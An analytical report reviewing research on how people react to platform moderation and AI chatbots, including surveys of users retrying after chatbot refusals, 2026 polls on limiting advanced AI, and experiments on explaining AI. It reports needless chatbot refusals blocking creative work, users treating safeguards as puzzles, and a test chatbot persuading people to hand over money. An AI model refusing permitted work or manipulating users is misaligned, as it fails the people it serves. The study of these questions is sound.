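Other users know that a platform is removing posts and think it is wrong to do so. During the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021, many Arab users accused Facebook of censoring pro-Palestinian posts. Some changed how they wrote Arabic so that Facebook's software could not read it. Others gave the app one-star reviews, and its rating in Google's app store fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 deleted Arabic posts from users and asked ten Arab annotators to judge each one. About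 60% of the annotators saw no violation of Facebook's rules, and 71% would have left the posts up. Users may have submitted the posts they felt most aggrieved about, so these figures probably overstate how often Facebook was wrong. But the protesters had grounds for their complaint, because Facebook later said that it had banned posts containing the Arabic word for "martyr", a general ban it has since lifted.

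### What an audit of TikTok measured

Ibrahim and Girmay tested a political version of the shadowban theory, that TikTok suppresses one side of an argument. In April 2026 they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and US immigration enforcement. Too few accounts posted about immigration to draw any conclusion on that subject.

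When the researchers treated every hourly count as separate evidence, one side seemed to reach fewer people per follower, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But a video's count at three o'clock is almost the same as its count at two. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of counts per video and ρ measures how closely counts of the same video resemble each other, from 0 to 1. There were about 184 counts for each relevant video and ρ was 0.98, so D is about 180. The 173,050 counts were therefore worth only about 960 independent observations, roughly one per video, and the videos came from a few dozen accounts. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. They also shuffled the political labels at random, so that no real difference could exist, and the hourly method still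 found one 95% of the time. Creators can make the same mistake at home. Someone who watches one video do badly for 50 hours has one piece of evidence, not 50.

Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that there was no moderate-to-large suppression, a slightly stronger claim than their data allow. They measured the gap as the chance that a random account on one side has more reach than a random account on the other, minus the chance of the reverse. The result was 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, but the margins of error extend to about 0.5. The audit rules out a very large bias but is consistent with a substantial one, such as a true value of 0.4, which would mean that the account on the favoured side has more reach in 70% of such comparisons.

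It also doesn't test what most suspicious users believe, that the platform is holding back their own posts. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers, and the researchers didn't test whether TikTok had demoted any particular video. They cite a study of roughly 25,000 US Twitter accounts, which found that individual shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots.

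### The urge to restore a freedom

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people sense a threat to a freedom they thought they had, they feel an urge to restore it, which psychologists call reactance. A teenager whose parents forbid a film may want to see it more, and may watch it partly to show that they can.

Reactance depends on what people believe about the obstacle. An empty shop shelf rarely angers anyone, but a shopkeeper who hides the last loaf might. Similarly, people should feel more reactance when they think a company has forbidden a chatbot to answer than when they think it can't answer, although no study covered here has tested this.

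Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of reactance in how users responded to 11.8 million Reddit removal notices from 2021 to 2025 in *Who, Why, and How*. For each user, they estimated the probability of self-censorship (posting far less afterwards), resistance (having an unusually high share of later posts removed) and compliance (neither).

Notices came from bots, an account shared by a forum's moderators, or a moderator's personal account. The average probability of self-censorship was lowest after a removal by a bot. It was 0.07 higher after a removal from a personal account and 0.09 higher after one from a shared account. Compliance was highest with bots, while resistance hardly differed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot as applying a rule to everyone, whereas a human moderator seems to be judging them. Bots also had easier cases. About 55% of their notices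 concerned matters such as an account being too new, compared with 15% of those from personal accounts. The pattern held within each type of violation, but bots may still have handled the more clear-cut removals of each type.

Compliance also varied with the reason for the removal, averaging 0.88 after formatting mistakes and 0.77 after harmful or illegal posts. Users tended to resist less when messages were warm or explained causes, and more when messages were long. The link with length was almost five times as strong for harmful posts as for account problems. Giving a reason may therefore help if the moderator keeps it short. But moderators may also write longer messages to users they expect to resist, in which case the length doesn't cause the resistance.

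The data don't show users' motives. A user who breaks the same rule five times may be defiant or may not have understood it. Someone who disguises their next forbidden post well enough to avoid detection counts as compliant, so the study would miss successful workarounds.

### Chatbot users who tried again

Some users of AI products reason much as social media users do. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romantic relationships with chatbots, found that people often blamed shorter or shallower replies on a model update or tighter censorship. "Was the filter reinforced this month?" one asked. Many posts requested or recommended services with looser rules, and several users left. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) reports similar complaints about OpenAI's video generator Sora. One user wrote, "AI allowed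 this yesterday but not today." Many Sora users accepted the need for rules but objected that nobody explained them or heard appeals. Others treated the rules as a puzzle to solve.

The findings on social media apply only partly to chatbots. A shadowban cuts off a user's audience, and the user may not notice for weeks. Most chatbot refusals are visible at once and happen in private, and the user can try again within seconds. People therefore need less of a theory about the system to attempt a workaround, and may try one just to see what happens.

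The most direct evidence comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a June and July 2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 351 remembered a chatbot refusing a request, and 231 (about two-thirds of that group and a quarter of the whole sample) had then tried to get what it had refused to give.

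| Reason for trying | People, out of 231 |
| --- | --- |
| Exploring what the chatbot can do and where its limits are | 129 |
| Entertainment | 121 |
| Looking for specific information | 120 |

The numbers add up to more than 231 because 103 people gave more than one reason. Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong".

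These figures are a poor measure of danger, because the survey counted any attempt to overcome a refusal, however harmless the request, and didn't record whether it worked. Its list of reasons included neither protest nor intent to harm, and few people would volunteer that they meant harm. It also didn't cover why people thought the chatbot had refused, so its results can't link workarounds to any folk theory. The survey dates from mid-2024, and chatbots and their refusals have changed a lot since.

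### Which motives an explanation could change

A simple model helps to separate the motives. Suppose someone tries again after a refusal if

E + p × (B − H) > C

where E is the enjoyment of trying, p the chance of success they expect, B the value of the answer to them, H the harm they think it would do, so far as they care about it, and C the effort and risk. A better explanation of the safeguard mainly changes H. Reactance can raise B, because the answer becomes more attractive once somebody has forbidden it.

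A curious person may enjoy trying to get around a safeguard enough to make it worthwhile, even with no chance of success. Explaining the harm won't make the attempt less fun, and people who enjoy puzzles may treat the explanation as a clue. A clear published list of the limits might satisfy those who only want to know where they are.

A novelist who needs a gory scene has a large B and sees no harm in the request, knowing what the scene is for. Frustration with such refusals is probably common. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a user survey, 26 of 170 complaints about chatbots concerned needless refusals and blocks on creative work. An explanation helps if it shows users what the chatbot misunderstood. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, a student pasted in an interview question about why "you" are qualified for a job, and ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student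 then asked how to answer the question and got a useful outline. This was hardly a workaround, since no rule prohibited the request. But when a safeguard does block a legitimate need, even a good explanation leaves the novelist without the scene. Explanations may also help less when refusals are frequent, as happened in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

If people object to a rule because they are mistaken about it, an explanation could change their minds. In the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024), the researcher Mayworm recommends that platforms explain why they suppress some kinds of content and stop denying that they do it. That would address the complaints about secrecy from Sora users, but it would do less for people who understand a rule and reject it. In the Facebook study, more annotators wanted the posts left up than thought the posts complied with the rules, so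 some evidently disagreed with the rules themselves.

For someone who wants to hurt people, the harm is a benefit, so explaining how dangerous an answer is may only confirm that it is worth having. A detailed account of what triggered the refusal could also help them avoid triggering it again. Similarly, according to Suchow and colleagues, platforms use shadowbans when they expect people to evade an open ban, for instance by creating a new account. A company can publish its rules and the reasons for them without revealing exactly how it detects violations, but this will mostly deter people who never meant any harm.

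## Public support for limits on advanced AI

Few people have any direct say in how companies build the most powerful AI systems, but they can vote, sign petitions and answer pollsters. By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that they wanted limits on advanced AI. Whether their theories of how AI works greatly influenced those answers is harder to establish.

### The polls of autumn 2026

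Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September. It also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Two more national polls followed within three weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, after warnings about rogue AI agents had set off a public debate. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults.

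| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The greater concern: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents harming it | 52% humans, 33% agents |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
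| Quinnipiac University Poll | What US AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Labow | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, about a quarter about right, 8% too slow |
| Labow | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

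The 73% who are concerned about human survival don't all expect a catastrophe. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire. The question was about something that "could potentially" happen, and almost half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

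CBS News found that most people worry about autonomous AI. Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and only a third chose autonomous AI. These results are compatible because people who feared both dangers could choose only one in the Quinnipiac poll.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI development is too fast (76% to 54%), but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control. However, people may mean different things by "human control". One person may be thinking of a machine that escapes from its makers, and another of a bank that lets software reject loan applications without anyone checking.

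### Why support for a pause can be 30% or nearly two-thirds

In a Bryson Gillette poll from a year earlier, published by the Future of Life Institute, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's sample wanted companies to stop. Opinion could have shifted in between, but the choice of answers probably explains most of the gap. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down may well support a pause when it is the only restriction offered, but choose "slow down" when that is an option. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to either stop or slow down.

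Other questions about the general direction of AI policy get similar answers. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 59% of respondents wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted as little as possible. In a review of the field, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when.

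Public opinion has changed slowly on questions that pollsters have repeated word for word, which are the safest way to measure change. In April 2025, 69% of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% said so in March 2026. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September 2026, when it was 53%. The news about rogue agents did not make people much more pessimistic about AI in everyday life, although it may have affected their fears about more powerful systems.

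### Who supports slowing or banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed analysis of what correlates with support for limits on AI. It uses a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, early in the ChatGPT era. Three statements measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation. Three more measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. People rated each statement from 1 to 7, and the average was a little above the midpoint for both slowing (4.8) and banning (4.7).

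The researchers then tried to predict these answers, adding predictors in stages. The effects below are in standard deviations. For example, among people who were alike on everything else in the analysis, those whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher had support for bans that was 0.59 standard deviations higher.

| Predictor | Slowing, before adding risk | Slowing, after adding risk | Bans, before adding risk | Bans, after adding risk |
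| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

Age, gender, income, politics and similar characteristics explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

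The result for trust in government is easy to misread. On its own, trust in government had almost no relationship with support for slowing AI down (a correlation of about −0.05). The positive effect appears only when the analysis compares people who trust AI companies equally. The two kinds of trust tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.50, and people who trust the companies mostly oppose a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.41. For two predictors, the effect of the first with the second held constant is

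effect = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each kind of trust with support, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Here that gives

(−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.21

which is close to the 0.23 in the table. A campaigner looking for people who favour a slowdown would therefore gain nothing by simply looking for people who trust the government. The likely supporters are those who trust the government more than they trust the companies.

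The label "trust" only loosely fits this measure, too, because two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The third asked directly about trust, and the published correlations imply that it would have had only about half the effect (0.11 instead of 0.23) with the other two kinds of trust held constant. People may support regulation partly because they think it would work.

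Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support, but its effect may be inflated. All four risk statements described AI as harmful or potentially harmful, and all three ban statements proposed a ban, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement would score high on both. One of the three statements about slowing down was worded in the opposite direction, which reduces this problem, and the effect of perceived risk is smaller there. Bullock and colleagues ran a statistical check that made the problem less of a concern, though they don't consider it definitive. Because the data come from a single survey, they also can't show whether people support bans because they fear AI or find reasons to fear AI because they already want it banned.

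None of the risk statements described how AI would cause harm, which is the bigger limitation for studying folk theories. Someone who expects AI to rebel and someone who expects a dictator to use it could both strongly agree that AI may harm future generations.

### Choosing between rules in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people to make trade-offs, which polls that ask only whether people want safety standards don't do. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each.

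Each participant compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, combines the features at random so that researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

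Safety had by far the largest effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Since people had to choose one proposal from each pair, safety-first proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%. Government control and international rules each had an advantage of only about 3 points. In China, the preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant, and Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to the firms.

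The experiment's 56–44 split is much closer than the 86% support for safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. The two aren't directly comparable, because every proposal in the experiment involved some regulation and most people liked even the less popular ones. But the experiment suggests that many people who want AI to be safe also value innovation and will sometimes choose it.

The study also measured agreement that AI requires regulation at all. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, as in the 2023 survey, but trust in technology firms and in government made no significant difference. This may be because someone can trust a company and still agree that its products need some rules, whereas trusting the company is a more obvious reason to oppose slowing it down. People who said they knew more about AI were also more likely to want regulation, so support for regulation doesn't come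 mainly from people who know little about AI.

People who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable, or who expected AI to affect them personally, preferred safety more strongly. The experiment randomly assigned the features of the proposals but not these beliefs, so it doesn't show that the beliefs caused the preference.

### Is it fear of autonomous AI, distrust or caution?

Most of the support for independent safety standards came from adults who did not consider autonomous agents a greater danger than human misuse. Only 33% of Quinnipiac's sample were more concerned about autonomous agents, so even if all of them supported the standards, another 53% of adults did too. Fear that AI may act on its own could still be one of their reasons. The experiments with the fictional assistant Corion do little to settle this, because describing it as autonomous raised perceived harm but did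 not measurably raise support for bans.

Distrust of AI companies is more common than that fear. In Quinnipiac's sample, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In May, 78% told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were seeking more power for themselves, and just as many said the companies wanted to replace workers. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. People who think a company will cut corners have good reason to want outside inspection, whatever they believe about how AI works.

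Distrust can't fully explain this support either. Only 14% of Quinnipiac's sample did not support the standards. Even if all of them were among the 26% who expressed no distrust of AI leaders, 12 of those 26 points, nearly half the group, would still support the standards. Rutgers University found that the share of Republicans with confidence in AI to act in the public interest rose from 45% to 56% between late 2024 and August 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 56% to 44%. Yet 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation in 2026, only slightly fewer than the 62% of Democrats.

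People may simply be careful about any powerful new technology. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 59.4% that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. Yet more people thought AI would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%), and about half disagreed that creating AI is wrong. This looks like caution rather than hostility, but pollsters would have to ask the same people about other technologies to show that the caution is general. If 86% also wanted independent safety standards for gene therapies or new aircraft, the AI result would be weak evidence about how people understand AI.

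These polls can't distinguish between the three explanations, because all three lead people to give the same answer. Someone who thinks of AI as only a tool may still want very strict rules for it, just as people want strict rules for explosives without thinking that explosives have intentions. One person can also have several reasons. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, was most worried that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own, and he also brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the president was letting AI companies "do whatever they want".

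Asking people about particular rules would distinguish the explanations better than asking about regulation in general, because people with different reasons for concern would favour different rules. The pairings of beliefs and rules below are inferred from the beliefs, not taken from polls.

| What the person thinks will cause the harm | The limits that would help most |
| --- | --- |
| AI that acts on its own | An off switch, and human approval before an AI agent takes important actions |
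| People who misuse a tool | Checks on who can use powerful models, and penalties for misuse |
| Companies that put profit first | Outside inspections, and liability for damage |
| Surprises from any new technology | Long trials before release |

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, included a question about one such rule. In June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. But even this rule appeals to people with different ideas of the danger, since an off switch would also stop a system that criminals had taken over or that a company had released too early. To identify people's reasons, pollsters would have to ask the same people what they think causes the danger and make them choose between rules like those in the table.

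### Messages about extinction, jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and picked the most and least compelling. This format made people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them call every message important. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came next, followed by inequality and mental health, which people more often picked as least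 compelling. Extinction did worst. It was the weakest or second-weakest theme for most groups, and only people aged 18 to 24 ranked it as high as fourth.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one can pull down the average. In the mental health theme, a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did so poorly that the average rose to neutral without it. A better message about extinction might also have done better. The test compared the messages only with one another, so it doesn't show how many people would act on the best message or whether any of them changed people's views on regulation. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risks, and the paper is partly a recommendation to other campaigners.

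The popularity of the jobs theme may not lead to much political action either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. People's theories about who can solve the problem seem to matter more here than their theories of how AI works.

In 2026 polls, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival. This is consistent with the message test, since someone can be concerned about extinction and still find a message about their children more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from before the test in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and the extinction message still came last.

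Fears about jobs have also grown. According to Gallup (2026), 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The best evidence that fear of losing control may have caught up comes from the AP-NORC survey, in which people were about as likely to want the government to prioritise human control of AI as to want it to protect workers. But human control covers much more than preventing extinction, and people could call both priorities very important without choosing between them. The message test also took place before leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated it since, so its ranking may be out of date.

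### From agreement to votes

Jain's poll is the clearest evidence that people can accept a frightening claim about AI without making it a political priority. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely made AI a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). The percentages are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger, but thinking extinction was likely seems to have had little connection with whether voters prioritized AI.

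Jain describes these voters as people who "don't care", which goes further than the figures support. They had only two choices, and someone who can't pay the rent may choose the cost of living while also caring about AI. They may also doubt that politicians can do anything about AI. Theusch, the truck driver, said he could do nothing to control where the technology was going.

AI was still not a leading issue for voters in November's congressional elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. On election day, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. About three in ten chose any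 other issue, including AI.

Polls show even less about what people would give up for safer AI. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development as a drawback, but 64% of Americans already think development is too fast, and most of them would see a slowdown as a benefit. The Fox News question mentioned a more serious drawback, falling behind countries like China, and eight in ten still chose the careful approach. But it offered no middle option, and few people like to say they oppose being careful.

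A better test would tell randomly chosen groups that the same safety law would add $2, $10 or $50 to their monthly bills, or delay new medical uses of AI by one, three or five years. The point at which support fell below half would show what the typical person was willing to give up. If people who think AI acts on its own accepted higher bills or longer delays than those who see it as a tool, that would also link folk theories to policy preferences more convincingly than another poll in which nearly everyone agrees.

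Even voters who would give up a lot for limits on AI may not know which party to vote for. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The choice is simpler when the issue is a data centre nearby. In another poll, cited by EconoTimes, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Many opponents may be thinking of noise or electricity bills, so their opposition is weak evidence of how they view advanced AI.

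None of these polls measured whether a candidate's position on AI changed anyone's vote. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when an issue is a low priority for the public, elites and institutions largely determine policy. A politician who votes against safety standards that 86% of people support may therefore lose few votes.

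## Whether explaining AI differently changes people's judgments

Experiments that give randomly chosen groups different explanations of AI come closer than polls to showing what people would want if they had a different theory of it. So far, new explanations have changed what people say about AI more easily than how they use it.

### Machine, tool or companion

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about LLMs, each under five minutes long. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described which tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with agency and intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction and basic explanation of how LLMs learn from data.

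In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups based on which ratings were correlated.

| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average for everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
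| Emotional, including intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two averages by about half a point. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers also drew conclusions about capacities it hadn't mentioned. But 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale, so probably few viewers were convinced that LLMs have feelings.

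Describing AI in less human-like terms can make it more appealing. People who watched the machine or tool video didn't see less of a mind in LLMs than people who watched no video, but the videos did affect attitudes. People who watched the tool video trusted LLM outputs more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31), and people who watched the machine video felt more positive about LLMs than those who watched no video.

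In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new people and also tested their behaviour. Each person had help from a fictional LLM called Theta in answering eight difficult factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Theta was wrong in half of its answers and contradicted itself in half, for example by saying that diving there was possible and then that the authorities had banned it.

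The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to LLMs, but the videos had no significant effect on how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which ranged from 74% to 77%. The machine video did lower agreement when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with about 62% across all groups. This looks like greater vigilance, but it wouldn't necessarily make people more accurate, because half of those answers were correct.

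Using Theta may also have weakened the videos' effect on beliefs. Among people who watched the companion video, those who had already answered the questions rated LLMs' cognitive capacities lower than those who had not (5.41 versus 5.83). This comparison was exploratory and barely statistically significant. If the result holds up, using a fallible chatbot for a few minutes can partly offset the effect of being told that chatbots are capable.

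Chen and colleagues measured only immediate effects. Their second study found that the companion video still worked nine months later, but it tested new people, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts after someone watches the video. Participants could also easily take the task lightly because nothing depended on their answers. The videos might affect behaviour more when people decide whether to confide in a chatbot, since whether they think the chatbot cares matters more then.

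### A writing assistant that made mistakes

Pilots and drivers oversee machines better when they understand how the machines work, so the same might be true of people who write with AI. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant called CoAuthor. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how CoAuthor works, including how an LLM generates suggestions from the text so far and how software filters them.

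Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job. CoAuthor offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had it put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five. The researchers expected the people who had seen the longer video to steer the assistant more and accept fewer mistakes.

Those people did understand CoAuthor better, according to a short test. But they didn't request, accept or edit suggestions at a significantly different rate, or give the assistant more instructions. Their letters contained more errors per word (d = 0.67, a medium-sized difference), and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

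Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made CoAuthor seem more competent, leading people to trust it too much. People who saw the longer video also found CoAuthor easier to use, although the difference was not significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The longer video may also have tired people, which could have made them miss spelling mistakes. They did worse on a simple question about whether CoAuthor uses AI, and the researchers suspect that the longer video contributed to this.

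The result needs repeating with more people. A pilot with eight participants found the opposite difference, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the system worked and 22% of those accepted by the others. The main study's analysis of accepted suggestions was also exploratory. Still, the explanation may have failed to help because people don't need to know how an LLM works to spot a misspelled word. A lesson on which errors to expect might have been more useful.

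Knowledge of AI may also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. That finding is correlational, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them overconfident.

Rismani and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on features that help people check suggestions, such as signals of quality and prompts to reflect. Research on medical diagnosis supports this. Lin describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. These doctors were 82% to 85% accurate,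 compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

### Teaching people when to trust an answer

Good teaching should make people reject bad advice without also making them reject good advice. One way to measure this is

discernment = share of good advice accepted − share of bad advice accepted

Someone who becomes suspicious of everything accepts less of both, so their discernment may not improve at all.

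In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong. Before starting, 19 students read a text on how ChatGPT predicts words, what its limitations are and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

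Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tried a longer, more practical approach with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail, where they also practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information.

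| Group | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonian students, general text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Estonian students, text on how ChatGPT works | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| French pupils, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
| French pupils, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |

In Estonia, the only statistically significant change was that students who read the longer text ignored more of ChatGPT's correct advice. Their discernment also fell, though this may be due to chance in such a small sample. In France, discernment rose. The rise was not significant by itself, but other results make a real benefit more likely. After using a bad prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers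 were correct, and got slightly higher marks.

The French result is promising but doesn't show which part of the workshop helped. The pupils learned how LLMs work and also practised, while the control group had no workshop. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable rather than individual pupils at random. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

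Telling people to be sceptical seems to help less than giving them practice. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. More specific warnings can work better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Brief animations and pictures about ChatGPT have also reduced people's stated intention to ask it high-risk health questions without affecting their intention to ask low-risk ones.

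Explaining an individual answer is different from explaining the system, and it can backfire. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more. Showing sources, which people can check, worked better. It encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones.

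A company can also make a chatbot less human-like without explaining anything. Lin cites experiments in which human-like features of an interface changed how people judged accuracy and risk. A warm conversational style can make people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it is wrong. But whether they check its answers depends largely on how much they already trusted chatbots, so a cooler tone may have little effect on people who trust them by default.

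### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people play a model in training. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, players predicted the next token, imitated example answers and chose the replies that human raters would prefer. Mistakes raised their error score. The comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Afterwards, all 274 participants talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a certain hotel.

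The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. In the comparison group, 32.4% of people agreed to hand over money for no cause. If the average effect applied to that request, the expected share among people who took the tutorial would be

odds = 0.58 × 0.324 / 0.676 ≈ 0.28

share = 0.28 / 1.28 ≈ 22%

The estimate is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew they wouldn't really pay anything.

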